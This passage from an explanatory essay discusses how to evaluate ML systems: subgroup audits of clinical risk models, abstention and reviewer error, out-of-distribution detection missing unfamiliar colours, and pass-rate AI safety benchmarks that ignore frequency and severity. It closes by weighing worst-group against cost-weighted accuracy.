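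A hospital can use the formula to ask whether the benefit of correct warnings outweighs the burden of false ones. If each positive prediction interrupts a nurse, the benefit of one correct warning has to outweigh the burden of about 6 false ones when 14.5% of warnings are correct, and of 24 when 4% are. The right figure for a particular hospital lies between these if staff silence repeated alerts for the same patient. These studies measure predictions and alerts, but an estimate of harm would also need to account for alerts that tired staff ignore.

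Two other clinical studies found problems in groups that an ordinary audit might leave out. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested an organ-failure score on the records of 64,015 intensive-care patients, 7.2% of whom died in intensive care. The score predicted deaths well overall, but less well for older patients and those whose main language was not English. Its predicted risks were especially unreliable for patients with missing demographic information, who also died more often.

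Average performance did not predict these weaknesses. A worst-group analysis would have found them if the analyst had treated "missing" as a group instead of discarding those records. The study tested the score on past records, so it identifies a risk for hospitals that adopt the score but does not measure harm to patients.

*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes four models for predicting readmission after bowel cancer surgery, with data covering 112,077 patients. The original researchers compared how often the models gave favourable predictions to different racial groups, and accepted ratios between about 0.80 and 1.25. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients and failed only for "Other", a mixed category of less than 6% of patients. That category may include people whose race was recorded wrongly, which makes it hard to say who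 is at risk.

An audit can also find no gap. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a trial of an AI system that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The trial found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex among its 626 participants. That is reassuring, although the trial was small for detecting such bias. About 108 participants were Black, and if they had the disease at the overall rate of 29%, only about 31 of them had it. If the system detected 28 of those 31 cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate among Black participants would be 75% to 97%.

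The researchers were more concerned about unequal adoption. Clinics that can't afford the system's usual camera can't offer the test, so the researchers adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera. Patients who never get the test aren't counted in any accuracy figure, average or worst-group, yet they may bear most of the remaining risk.

### The cases that a model hands on

The cases that a model hands on to reviewers are not a random sample, so the reviewers' error rate on a random sample may not be the right one to use in the formula.

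*SIFT* reports the clearest figures. Its detector assesses whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The table compares the 49% of samples on which the detector returned a verdict with the rest.

| | Detector abstained | Detector gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's final answer was correct | 48.1% | 67.3% |
| Reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer | 52.3% | 61.8% |
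| Sample tested a change of language model | 41.7% | 15.1% |
| Average length, in tokens | 412 | 287 |

At 49% coverage, these figures imply that about 57.5% of all the final answers were correct. The detector gave a verdict on about 57% of the samples with correct answers but only 38% of those with wrong ones. The samples it covered were therefore easier than the rest, and its error rate on them is probably lower than it would be on typical samples.

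A correct final answer is only an indirect sign that a sample is easy to check, because it mainly reflects how hard the question was for the language model. But the differences in length and origin support the same conclusion.

This kind of selection can erase the benefit of abstention. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors get 15% of ordinary cases wrong. It therefore expects them to make about 35 errors on the 230 cases that model B passes to them. With the model's own errors, the total would be 62, compared with 100 if the model answered every case. But if the doctors get 30% of these harder cases wrong, the total is 96, and their 230 reviews prevent only four errors.

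*SIFT*'s expected-cost formula weights every abstention equally and leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. Under this formula, the best coverage is 54% for real-time monitoring, where missing a problem is very harmful, and 78% for educational assessment. These percentages are best read as illustrations, because the calculation uses an error rate of 15.2% at 50% coverage, while the main results list a higher rate, 20.3%, at a lower coverage of 45%.

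The cases a model abstains on may differ from those it answers in ways that have little to do with difficulty. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on skin images without ink marks, then tested whether methods for rejecting unfamiliar inputs would flag images with ink. One widely used method, the Mahalanobis score, was much better at flagging red ink, which resembles the colour of a skin lesion, than black ink, with a difference in AUROC of 31.5%.

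Ink colour might have coincided with some other difference between the images. To check this, Anthony and colleagues changed the colours of a different object, the colour charts in some of the photographs, and left the rest of each picture alone. They tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks, and most did worse when the unfamiliar object looked unlike the part of the image that the network had learned to use.

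One suggested reason is that colour varies a lot in the network's internal representation, and methods such as the Mahalanobis score give less weight to high-variance directions. A large change in colour may therefore have little effect on the score.

In a clinic, the abstention rate could look normal while the system answers images it should have abstained on. If one hospital marks lesions in red and another in black, the same system might abstain on most of the marked images at the first and answer most of them at the second. Patients at the second hospital would then get more automatic answers on images unlike those in the training data.

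### Safety benchmarks that count passes and failures

AI safety benchmarks often leave out the frequency and severity terms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026). For 166 of these (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refused. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

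A pass rate is an average over a benchmark's prompts, and the mix of prompts may be very different from real use. Suppose two chatbots each fail 2% of the prompts on their benchmarks. If the first chatbot's users make requests like those in its benchmark once in 1,000 conversations, and the second's do so once in 10,000, the first will fail on such requests ten times as often per conversation. Yu and colleagues do a similar calculation and also find that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

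Severity can change the comparison again. A model that gives mildly rude answers to 2% of prompts has the same pass rate as one that gives dangerous medical advice to 2%. Separate scores for each type of harm would show the difference. Reporting only the worst of these scores would not be enough, since the type with the most failures might be the least serious.

Yu and colleagues also found that 170 benchmarks tested only risks their makers had defined in advance. Just five were classed as covering well-documented problems that safety tests rarely include, such as distribution shift and unequal harm to vulnerable groups. Most safety benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about the failures that worst-group accuracy and robust coverage are meant to reveal.

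It is reasonable to use pass rates because they are easy to measure and repeat, and a developer can use them to check whether a new version of a model is worse than the last. Estimates of severity can also seem more precise than they are. Yu and colleagues put the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000, but they describe this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that depends on typical assumptions about severity. One very serious incident could push the actual liability far higher.

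### Which target to choose

The strongest practical reason to use worst-group accuracy is that developers often don't know what share of future cases each group will make up. Suppose a developer has to choose between models A and B, and the minority group could be anywhere from 2% to 50% of cases. B's overall accuracy is 1.8 points lower than A's if the share is 2%, but 8.9 points higher if it is 50%. Unless the developer has good evidence that the share will be small, B is the safer choice.

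There is also a moral argument that does not depend on uncertainty. When a model is judged by average accuracy, a group can get poor service simply because it is small. Its members may reasonably object that their group's size does not justify a hospital or police force accepting more mistakes about them. A minimum standard for every group would address this objection directly.

Those who prefer average or cost-weighted accuracy can reply that errors in large groups affect people too. In the CelebA experiments described earlier, group DRO classified about 84 more blond men correctly but made about 440 more errors overall. Misclassifying hair colour does little harm, but if each error were a missed diagnosis, a hospital would need a very good reason to accept that exchange. The group with the lowest accuracy may also be the one least harmed by each error.

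The case for cost weighting is stronger when the mix of inputs is known and stable. A company that processes the same mix of invoices each month can count each kind and estimate what an error costs. It doesn't need to prepare for a month in which every invoice is of the hardest kind, but it would still have to check that the mix had stayed the same.

The choice of measure sometimes hardly matters. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, differences by age and sex were below 2 percentage points for skin images, and most models, including those with standard training, performed well with small gaps. But on eye images, the rate of missed disease differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. A hospital deploying that eye model would have to decide how much this difference mattered.

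The main disagreement is about whether anyone can set the weights fairly. Cost weighting looks more complete because it includes everything in one total, but someone has to choose the weights, and in the police example the people who felt the loss of leads also controlled the threshold. Worst-group accuracy has no explicit weights, but it still implies a relative weight. At a minority share of 2%, choosing B over A prevents 4 minority errors per 1,000 cases and adds about 22 majority errors, so the choice makes sense only if a minority error is at least 5.4 times as bad as a majority error.

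Neither target protects a group that nobody has identified. A search such as OODSelect may find examples on which otherwise more accurate models do worse, but someone still has to work out what those examples have in common before estimating how often such cases occur or how much harm an error on them would do.

A sensible compromise is to limit the rate of the harmful error in every group, then choose the option with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the limit. In the police test, a maximum false-match rate of 2% in every group would have ruled out a threshold of 0.80 and allowed 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the rate of correct matches by 1.6 points on the laboratory's images. The drop could be much larger on the blurred pictures that police often have, so the police would need to measure it on those pictures before setting the limit.
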